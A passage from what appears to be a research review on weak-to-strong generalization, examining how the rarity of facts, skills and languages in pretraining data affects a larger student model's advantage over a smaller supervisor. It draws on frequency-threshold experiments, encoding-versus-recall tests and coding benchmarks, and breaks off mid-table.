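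Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning. They treat the supervisor's labels as a pointer to a concept that the pretrained student already has. They prove that a student can surpass its supervisor this way, but that naive fine-tuning on the labels has fundamental limitations, which a label-refinement method overcomes. Yao and colleagues interpret the framework as requiring the target to be a mixture of concepts already in the pretrained model. If those concepts are missing, fine-tuning only teaches the student the supervisor's systematic errors. A rare domain would therefore meet the requirement if it recombines familiar concepts, but not if it adds a new one.

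### Gains without pretraining

A student's success in a rare domain does not prove that it brought relevant knowledge or skill from pretraining, because several proofs show that gains can also come from other sources.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second layer learns. The supervisor has few random features and the student has many more. Neither is pretrained, yet the student can outperform the supervisor simply because it is larger. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the student in this setting as having to stop training early, before it fits the supervisor's mistakes. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that such gains have inherent limits, though they can still be substantial. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong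 Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows for a related model that the improvement can change the scaling law of the test error, which is how fast error falls as resources grow.

A student can gain by correcting a badly tuned supervisor. In a one-number example from Li and Cai, the correct value is 1, the supervisor's label is 2, and the student's training procedure halves whatever label it receives. The student therefore gets the right answer, and beats its own ceiling, since the same procedure applied to the correct label would give 0.5.

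*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a general version for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty that shrinks the learned weights. A student with a suitable penalty can compensate for a supervisor's penalty that was too small. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, this mechanism gives the student no advantage. The gain comes from correcting a flaw in the supervisor's training, not from what the student knows.

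The structure of the examples can also help a student outdo its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses simplified images that contain easy signals, hard signals or both, much as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. The supervisor can use only the easy signals and guesses when an image has only hard ones. When an image contains both, the supervisor can label it correctly from the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from the same image. The student can then use the hard signal on images that lack the easy one. Because the student starts from random weights, it gains this ability during fine-tuning.

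In one of the paper's two settings, which it calls the "data-scarce regime", fine-tuning examples are scarce relative to the noise in them. The term does not refer to data-scarce domains. In this regime, the student fits all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new examples is either close to optimal or clearly degraded, depending on how many fine-tuning examples it had. The paper calls the supervisor a "pretrained weak model" only because it has already trained on correct labels. The student has no pretraining, so the results do not show what happens when pretraining covers a subject thinly.

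Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyze a supervisor that learns from so few correct labels that its own labels are barely better than guesses. They prove that as the number of these weak labels grows, the student goes from guessing to nearly perfect accuracy. In some cases, the same student would have failed if it had trained only on the supervisor's few correct labels.

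Part of the effect resembles averaging out random mistakes, but the supervisor's mistakes here are not independent. They all follow from one rule, which the student could imitate exactly. It does not, because its features emphasise the correct direction more strongly than the supervisor's do. Wu and Sahai describe these features as an idealised version of what pretraining provides. Their student therefore does not need to know the answers in advance, but it does need features that already favour the right distinction, and pretraining may not provide them for a rare domain.

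Yao and colleagues list this result among those that depend on pretraining. They accept that other proofs, including that of Medvedev and colleagues, establish gains without it. They reply that these proofs show what is statistically possible under particular assumptions, while in large language models gains appear reliably in practice because of pretraining. The distinction is fair, but their own impossibility result also depends on assumptions. They chose tasks with no simple trend to represent abilities that a model cannot learn from scratch, so their choice of task partly builds in the need for pretraining. A rare domain with simple regularities may be closer to the tasks on which an unpretrained student can succeed.

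The theories don't establish how rare a subject can be before the strong student loses its knowledge advantage. The model of Yao and colleagues comes closest to including frequency, through the strength of the relevant pattern and the number of pretraining samples, but it takes the supervisor as given. None of the models pretrains a small and a large learner on the same text and compares what each retains as a subject becomes rarer. Experiments would have to determine whether the larger learner can retain a subject at a lower frequency.

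## Pretraining experiments that control how often facts appear

Researchers can test whether a larger model retains rarer facts by pretraining models of several sizes on the same text and varying only how often certain facts appear in it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this by mixing biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and counting how many biographical details each model could reproduce. Because the people were invented, the models could not have learned these details anywhere else.

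### Invented biographies in web text

Each person has a random name and five attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. A biography states these in five sentences. Each time the biography recurs, its sentences come in a new order, with wording drawn from a small set of templates. To test a model, the researchers give it the beginning of one of these sentences and check whether it produces the exact ending. Guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time. The test shows whether the model has encoded a fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in its original context. Using the fact to answer an ordinary question may be harder.

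The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the total. The models used the architecture of the open Pythia family and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. The smaller models' accuracy was close to zero, but above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture.

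The second experiment held model size constant and varied the share of biographies in the training text. A 70-million-parameter model scored 0.4% when biographies made up 20% of the text, 7.3% at 30%, and 58.1% at 45%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. The same jump appeared in the models' prediction error, a continuous measure, so the near-zero scores probably don't mask a gradual build-up of partial knowledge.

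At a ratio of 20%, the failing models still scored near zero after much longer training. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long and the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, so the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times.

Another set of runs shows even more clearly that learning a fact depends on how often it appears relative to everything else the model is learning, not on its total number of exposures. Three 70-million-parameter models each saw every biography about 400 times, but with different amounts of web text in between. The model scored 0.5% when biographies made up 20% of the training data, 39.7% when they made up 40%, and 87.1% when they made up 80%.

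### How limited capacity produces a threshold

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store the biographies. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each fact appears 100 times. One person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 140 million bits.

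Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing a well-trained model to someone packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that will fit. Everything a model might learn takes up capacity and reduces its prediction error by some amount. An ideal learner would use each unit of capacity where it reduces the error most.

Web text contains a practically endless supply of patterns to learn. A model's first bits of capacity go to grammar and common words, and later bits go to patterns that help less and less. A bit used to store a fact helps equally in a model of any size, because its value depends on how often the fact comes up. A small model therefore fills its capacity with patterns that help more than a rare fact would, while a large enough model has room for the fact as well.

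The threshold follows from a little calculus. Suppose that a model with capacity M has an error on web text of

constant + k/M^α

where k and α describe how quickly the error falls as models grow. One more bit spent on web text then reduces the error by about αk/M^(α+1). One bit spent on a fact that appears with frequency f reduces it by about f. The model should start learning the fact when the second quantity exceeds the first, so

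threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The jump is sharp because every biography was equally common. Once one was worth learning, they all were.

This account also explains an odd result with the 410-million-parameter model. At a mixing ratio of 20% and with all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, its accuracy was 0.4%. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of the biographies and repeated them more often to keep the ratio the same, accuracy rose to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared only 10% less often than at 56.25%, yet accuracy fell to 1.2%.

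A subject's total share of the pretraining text can therefore mislead anyone choosing a data-scarce domain. A small subject whose few facts recur often may be easier to learn than a large one whose facts each appear once or twice.

### How the threshold falls with model size

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies declined steeply. The biographies made up 1% of the training text. Starting from the most common group, they found the first one on which a model scored below 80% and used its frequency as that model's threshold frequency.

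The threshold fell with model size, following a power law with an exponent of −1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of −(α + 1). The researchers estimated α separately, from how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. Their estimate of 0.283 gives a predicted exponent of −1.283, which is fairly close to the measured value, considering that the prediction uses no information about how models learn facts.

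An exponent of 1.152 means that a student ten times larger than its supervisor can learn facts about 14 times rarer, since 10^1.152 ≈ 14. With the predicted exponent, the facts could be 19 times rarer. The larger of the two public models that EleutherAI used is 16 times the size of the smaller. If both had trained on the same text, the larger one could learn facts about 24 times rarer under the measured law.

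### An advantage that grows before it vanishes

Applying Gu and colleagues' law to weak-to-strong experiments is an inference, because they did not study weak supervision. The supervisor and the student each have a threshold frequency, and the student's is lower. In pretraining, both models learn facts that are more common than the supervisor's threshold, only the student learns facts between the two thresholds, and neither learns facts below the student's. As a domain gets rarer, the student's advantage in factual knowledge should therefore first grow and then vanish.

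Suppose the supervisor learns facts that appear at least 1,400 times per trillion tokens, and a student ten times its size learns those that appear at least 100 times. If every fact in a domain were equally common, the student's advantage would cover the whole domain when the facts appeared between 100 and 1,400 times, and would be zero otherwise. Real domains contain both well-known and obscure facts, so the advantage grows and then shrinks gradually as the domain's facts become rarer. The table shows invented domains in which the most common fact appears 100 times as often as the rarest, and the facts are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale.

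| Typical mentions of a fact per trillion tokens | Facts the supervisor knows | Facts the student knows | Student's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1,400 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 140 | 0% | 57% | 57 points |
| 14 | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| 1.4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

On a two-choice test, guessing would halve the gap in scores.

If this is right, a researcher can't tell from the supervisor's score whether scarcity has widened the advantage or removed it. In the last three rows, the supervisor has learned none of the facts, while the student may have learned more than half of them or none. Gu and colleagues similarly warn that, when choosing training data, a small model's score on a small domain may be little or no help in predicting how a larger model will do.

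When a fact's frequency falls between the two thresholds, the student knows the fact only because it has read it. For isolated facts, the latent advantage therefore consists of the leaked answers that the rare domain was meant to exclude. Going below the student's threshold removes both the advantage and the leaked answers, as would filtering the domain completely out of the pretraining data. An advantage without leaked answers would have to come from something the student can apply to questions it has never seen, such as a method.

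### Thresholds for skills

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a simple calculation, the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the modified collection with web text at various ratios. Accuracy again stayed low and then rose sharply, both as models grew and as the modified collection's share of the mixture increased.

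The models did more than memorise answers. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million different problems. In a typical run, a model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of them, yet it solved 60% of problems drawn at random from the full range.

In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. These examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical collection, which was half of the training text. A possible explanation, based on the knapsack account, is that a method takes up a fixed amount of capacity and helps with every problem of its kind, whereas each biography takes up its own capacity and must be useful enough by itself to be worth storing. A model may therefore learn a rare domain with general rules from a share of the text too small for learning isolated facts.

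Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and inserted two artificial tasks that ordinary text would not contain. One was to work out the order of 100 arbitrary symbols from pairwise comparisons. The other was modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. They kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing and varied how often examples appeared, from about 1,000 per training step to one every ten steps.

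Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and could solve pairs they had not seen. In modular addition, only larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to solving new ones. At lower frequencies the larger models failed too, which fits the second half of the inference, that the advantage disappears when data is scarce.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens between one rare example and the next. A small model learns a little from a rare example, but ordinary text soon overwrites it. A larger model already fits ordinary text well, so training on that text changes it less, and it retains what it learned until the next rare example. To test this, they kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in bunches, and found that longer gaps between bunches led to worse learning. This interference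 account is compatible with the knapsack account, because it describes how training might produce the knowledge that the knapsack account predicts for an ideal learner. But interference also implies that two domains with the same overall frequency could differ in how learnable they are.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a threshold at a much lower mixing ratio. They trained models of 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. When sentences stating the correct comparison made up 0.01% of the training text, the models never learned the task and instead chose a country by its position in the question. At 0.1%, they began to learn it. Chan and colleagues regard this as corroborating Gu and colleagues. But these controlled runs used only one model size, so they support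 the existence of a threshold without testing whether it depends on size.

### Limits of the evidence

The main experiments by Gu and colleagues used mixing ratios of 10% to 45%, far above anything natural. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model family. The frequency of each fact was less extreme. At the 30% ratio where the 70-million-parameter model began to learn, each biography appeared about once per 100 million tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would still contain 10,000 mentions, probably many more than an obscure fact receives.

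Applying the law to rare facts and large models therefore means extrapolating. For a model 100 times larger, with 7 billion parameters, the law would predict a threshold of about one mention per 20 billion tokens. The experiments can't confirm this. Gu and colleagues saw a sharp rise with the mixing ratio in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained those models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies respectively. They also couldn't repeat every experiment with different random seeds, although three repetitions of the 70-million-parameter experiment gave consistent results.

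Models can also learn facts that make up very little of their training text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added descriptions of fictional entities to the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 26 million of its 210 billion tokens, or about 0.01%. During training, an algorithm adjusted how often the descriptions appeared to keep the model's knowledge close to a target. The finished model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly. This shows again that the share of text devoted to a set of facts is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a model learns them. The result is still consistent with the threshold, because a small share of the text can repeat a few facts often.

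Other work only partly supports a single threshold set by frequency. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same Wikipedia text, and found that they did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones, which is what one would expect near the thresholds. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) fits a curve in which retention rises smoothly with repetition, then collapses when repetition becomes excessive. The smooth rise does not look like a threshold. The collapse matters little for rare domains because it concerns heavily repeated material.

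The most important limitation is probably that the invented biographies share one format and contain facts that are about equally hard to learn. Gu and colleagues expect a less distinct transition in a mixed collection such as Wikipedia, because its contents vary in difficulty and may have different thresholds. They argue that the law still applies to each piece of knowledge. To support this, they trained models on Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. Discarding half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often led a model to learn four times as many facts. So repetition matters a great deal in natural text too, though this result doesn't establish a sharp threshold there.

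They also checked the law on existing models with PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions. Because it was hard to count how often each fact appeared in the pretraining text, they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages as a proxy. For each model, they estimated how popular a subject had to be for accuracy to reach 60%. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, but the exponent varied between families.

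Page views measure what people look up, which is only loosely related to what a model was trained on, so the check supports the direction of the law much better than its exponent. The relationship is also noisy. Gu and colleagues used a fit across 30 models to estimate GPT-4's size and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models recall scholarly references more accurately as model size and the amount of published work on a topic increase, and that the improvement is gradual. This is consistent with each fact having its own threshold, but the overall trend would look much the same if recall of each fact improved gradually.

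## How well small and large models know rare facts

Invented biographies let researchers control how often a fact appears in training data, but a weak-to-strong experiment would use existing models and real subjects. Early tests of existing models suggested that scarcity removes the large models' advantage, because they seemed to know few more of the rarest facts than small models did. More recent work distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it can produce when asked, and finds that large models store many rare facts that they don't produce in response to ordinary questions.

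### Early tests

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many pretraining documents could have taught a model the answer to each of thousands of trivia questions. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

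They then tested models whose pretraining text is public, including the BLOOM family, which ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

People with background text to read did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining a model. They pretrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and pretrained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but changed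 little on those that had had few, because the original model already did poorly on them. The model's knowledge therefore does seem to come from the relevant documents. Deleting the documents for these few hundred questions, many of them about common facts, removed about 30% of the collection, so thorough filtering can take out much of the training data.

Larger models still did better on rare facts, but the gains were small. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in model size added about the same number of points to BLOOM's accuracy. If that trend continued far beyond the data, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

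Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about how much size helps with rare facts. They built PopQA, a question set that Gu and colleagues later used to check their law. It covers 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. Over all the questions, GPT-3 scored 35% and a 20-billion-parameter model 25%. That 10-point gap shrank to 3 points on the 4,000 least popular questions, where GPT-3 scored 19% and the 20-billion-parameter model 16%. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 15% on those questions.

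Even the 3 points are hard to interpret. Models can sometimes guess a nationality from a name, or give the most common answer, such as red for a colour, so some of the 15% is probably guesswork. GPT-3 also had no worked examples in its prompt, while the other models had 15. Still, anyone relying on these results would have expected little gap between supervisor and student on rare facts.

### Separating encoding from recall

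Both studies scored a model only on whether it answered correctly. A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but could not recall it for that question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases. They tested 13 models with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

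To test whether a model has encoded a fact, researchers give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the answer, typically about 100 words. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of the founders, and breaks off before the name of the bassist who joined them. The model makes eight attempts to continue the passage and eight to answer a question about the missing name. It counts as having encoded the fact if more than half of its attempts are correct on at least one of the two tasks.

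To test recall, the model is given four short questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and the other two ask the reverse, which band he formed with the other three. The model must answer all four correctly more than half the time. It takes this part of the test both with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate text before answering. The encoding test never allows thinking, because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

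GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a later summary of the work, reports that the models failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and still failed on 11% to 12% with thinking.

Across the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 15% of the facts it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded. This is probably right, but a model that has encoded a fact is also likely to know related facts, and could sometimes infer the answer from those instead.

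For the strongest models, rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.3% of the popular facts and 95.8% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 82.5% of the popular ones without thinking but only 61.2% of the rare ones. GPT-5 encoded 91% of the rare facts. Multiplying that by its recall rates, it could recall about 48% of all the rare facts without thinking and about 72% with it. Ordinary questions would therefore understate how many rare facts GPT-5 had encoded.

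### Four models from one family

Calderon and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, are the closest match to a weak-to-strong experiment. They tested versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, any two of which could serve as supervisor and student. From smallest to largest, the models encoded 14%, 43%, 64% and 76% of all the facts. Without thinking, they recalled 1%, 10%, 24% and 36%.

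Calderon and colleagues take these results to show that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily have better access to them. Even with thinking allowed, the share of all facts that a model had encoded but could not recall grew from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. However, a model that stores more facts also has more that it can fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% to 47%. Larger Gemma models therefore seem to be better at both storing facts and recalling them.

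The table compares popular and rare facts for the three larger models. The last two columns show the share of all facts in each group that the model could recall without thinking, which is the encoding rate multiplied by the model's recall rate for encoded facts.

| Gemma 3 model | Popular facts encoded | Rare facts encoded | Popular facts recalled | Rare facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 56.2% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 5.6% |
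| 12 billion | 74.2% | 49.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% |
| 27 billion | 88.1% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Gap between largest and smallest | 31.9 points | 33.7 points | 31.3 points | 15.7 points |

Suppose the 4-billion-parameter model is the supervisor and the 27-billion-parameter model is the student. The student's advantage on the four questions falls from 31 points for popular facts to 16 for rare ones, but its advantage in what the models have encoded is just as large for rare facts. If each group contains a fifth of the facts, or about 430, these gaps have standard errors of roughly 2 to 3 points. The drop on the four questions is then too large to be chance, while the two encoding gaps are indistinguishable.

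When the supervisor is the weaker 1-billion-parameter model, the 27-billion-parameter student's lead in encoding falls from 71 points on popular facts to 55 on rare ones. The supervisor encoded only 17.5% of the popular facts and about 11% of the rare ones, so rarity mostly reduced what the student had learned. Both comparisons fit the account based on threshold frequencies, in which the student's advantage grows as facts become rarer and then shrinks once the student starts to miss them too. But they do not test it cleanly, because these are finished commercial models that may differ in more than size.

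Some of the difference between encoding and recall also comes from how Calderon and colleagues define the two. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but to recall the fact it must answer all four questions, including the reverse questions, which models are worse at. If only the two questions in the original direction counted, the 27-billion-parameter model would recall 73% of the facts it had encoded and the 4-billion-parameter model 54%. The gap over all the facts would then be about 32 points, close to the gap of 33.5 points in encoding. An ordinary quiz with no reverse questions might therefore hide less of the student's advantage than the table suggests, though Calderon and colleagues don't give these figures for rare facts alone.

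### Finding knowledge that a quiz misses

A poor score on questions about rare facts is therefore weak evidence that a strong student lacks the knowledge. Data scarcity may have hidden the student's advantage without removing it.

Whether fine-tuning can bring that knowledge out is a separate question. The most relevant evidence is in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which compares what three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters express with what their internal states contain. For each question, the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured how often a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. Some methods used only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. Another applied a linear classifier to the model's internal activity. The researchers say a model has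 hidden knowledge if the classifier ranks answers better than every probability-based method.

The experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The classifier measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best other method, 14% more for the Llama model and 57% more for the Gemma model. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer first. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it.

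The classifier learned from labelled answers to other questions, so the labels could not have taught it the facts in the test. They drew out knowledge that the model already had, which is what a weak supervisor's labels are supposed to do. But the experiment was easier than a weak-to-strong one, because the labels were correct and most were for questions that the model could already answer. A supervisor that has never learned a rare subject would give much worse labels for it. *Inside-Out* also does not show whether larger models have more hidden knowledge, because its three models were of similar size.

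Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking before answering helps models recall stored facts, even for simple questions that need no chain of reasoning. It produces correct answers they would otherwise almost never give. But a model that makes up a false fact while thinking is more likely to answer wrongly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, recall facts as well as they can, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. A model's score with thinking may therefore still understate what it has stored.

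Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step helped the larger ones more. With this prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model recalled about 21% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 11% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On rare facts, this widens the gap in recall between the two models from 16 points to about 21, which is still much smaller than the 34-point gap in encoding.

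The test format also matters. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the 27-billion-parameter model recognised 79% of the facts it had encoded when questions ran in the original direction and 84% when they were reversed. The 4-billion-parameter model recognised 60% and 63%. Many weak-to-strong tasks require a model to choose or judge an answer instead of producing one, so they may underestimate the student's knowledge less than open questions do. To decide whether a rare domain is usable, researchers would do better to give both models multiple-choice questions or passages to complete than to rely on open questions.

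If the student's hidden knowledge consists of isolated facts, a low quiz score does not rule out pretraining leakage. A student that can complete a Wikipedia passage with an obscure name has almost certainly read that name in pretraining, even if it scores low on the quiz.

### How far the results extend

Testing whether a model can complete a passage may overstate how many facts it can use. A hundred words of the original text are a strong cue, and a model might reproduce a sentence it has seen many times without being able to use the fact in any other way. Some answers may also be guessable from the passage, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude those.

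They showed that the results do not depend on occasional lucky answers. When they required practically every attempt to be correct, the share of facts that the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to encode rose only from 23% to 26%, and for the 4-billion-parameter model from 57% to 62%. The results could still depend on the cue, but the tests with multiple-choice questions and thinking make this less of a concern for the larger models, which could use much of what they had encoded without seeing the passage. The concern is more serious for a weak supervisor, because the smallest Gemma model recognised only 33% to 40% of the facts it had encoded.

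A more serious limitation is that the "rare" facts were not very rare. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour for pretraining, and a model trained on Wikipedia sees even the pages with few readers. Page views probably better reflect how often a fact appears elsewhere on the web. Calderon and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy for frequency and expect a direct measure to show stronger trends. The finding that frontier models encode nearly everything therefore applies to Wikipedia, and may not apply to a parish register or unpublished court records.

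WikiProfile also doesn't cover most of what people mean by rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on rare diseases, local laws, the procedures of lower courts, traditional crafts and the history of communities whose records were digitised late. Much of this is practical knowledge that people seldom write down and that sentence-completion questions cannot test. In one study the survey describes, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's relevant signs and symptoms. These failures could come from missing knowledge, poor recall or weak medical reasoning, and a diagnosis score alone can't distinguish them.

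The student hasn't learned facts rarer than its threshold frequency, so thinking and fine-tuning can't recover them, and a score near zero means that it doesn't know them. None of these studies shows where that threshold lies for a current large model. Researchers could look for it by giving a model passages from increasingly obscure collections and finding where it can no longer complete them.

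## How well models handle rare human and programming languages

Languages differ from isolated facts because much of what people do in one language carries over to another. A model that has seen little code in a programming language may still know how to sort a list, and a few lines of sample code may show it how to write the sort in that language's syntax.

A large model can outperform a small one in a rare language for three reasons. It may know more of the language, such as its vocabulary or syntax. It may apply better skills from related languages and tasks. Or it may learn faster from examples and corrections.

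Data scarcity removes the large model's knowledge advantage once a language is so rare that neither model has learned any of it. The large model can still use skills it learned from other languages, though these help less when the rare language is unlike them. It can also still learn quickly, but this shows only when it is given material to learn from, and a rare language has little. Neither advantage depends on leaked answers, so a rare language could in principle avoid leakage without making the two models equal.

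### Knowledge of the language itself

*Beyond Log Likelihood* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on exam questions in seven low-resource languages. Before fine-tuning, they averaged only 7.1% and 7.7%, respectively. The questions have up to ten answer options, so guessing would score at least 10%, and the models were probably failing to give usable answers at all. After fine-tuning on 95,000 examples, both averaged about 16%. Llama reached 14% in Wolof and 16% in Zulu, while Qwen reached 13% and 10%, respectively. With a strong ceiling that close to guessing, there would be very little performance for weak labels to recover.

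*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) compares Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. It scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. Without any help, Gemini scored 65 and Llama 51 when translating Nepali into English, and 41 and 24 for Guarani. Gemini's lead disappeared for Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no text online, where both models scored about 13. However, the two models come from different families and may differ in much besides size.

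Programming languages allow a finer comparison because researchers can set the same problems in each language and check the answers by running the code. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into nine languages. Two of these, Gleam and MoonBit, are so new that the four models tested had seen very little of them. The table compares OpenAI's o3-mini, which has roughly 200 billion parameters according to the paper, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

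| Language | Public GitHub repositories | o3-mini | Qwen 3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9% | 70.0% | 19 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4% | 64.7% | 22 |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1% | 40.3% | 40 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1% | 54.5% | 15 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0% | 27.0% | 57 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2% | 44.8% | 28 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1% | 28.2% | 24 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0 |
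| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0 |

The gap between the two models averages 20 points in the two common languages, 33 in the five less common ones, and zero in the two newest. This rise and fall matches what threshold frequencies predict for facts. The pattern is rough, since Haskell and Lua differ far more than their repository counts suggest. The two models also come from different families.

Most failed programs in Gleam and MoonBit had syntax errors. The share was about two-thirds for GPT-4o and as high as 90% for o3-mini in Gleam, compared with less than 10% in most of the other languages. The models may well have known how to solve many of the problems but not how to write the solutions in these languages. The scores of zero also come from models whose training data is now old, and newer models have probably seen more of both languages.

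Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, provide a comparison within one family. They tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on nearly 200 problems in each of 20 programming languages. These are the scores when the models could think before answering:

| Qwen3 model | Python | Java | TypeScript | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.1% | 21.8% | 37.7% | 13.3% |
| 14 billion | 37.8% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
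| 32 billion | 37.8% | 39.9% | 40.2% | 37.8% |
| 235 billion | 36.7% | 47.3% | 41.7% | 52.0% |

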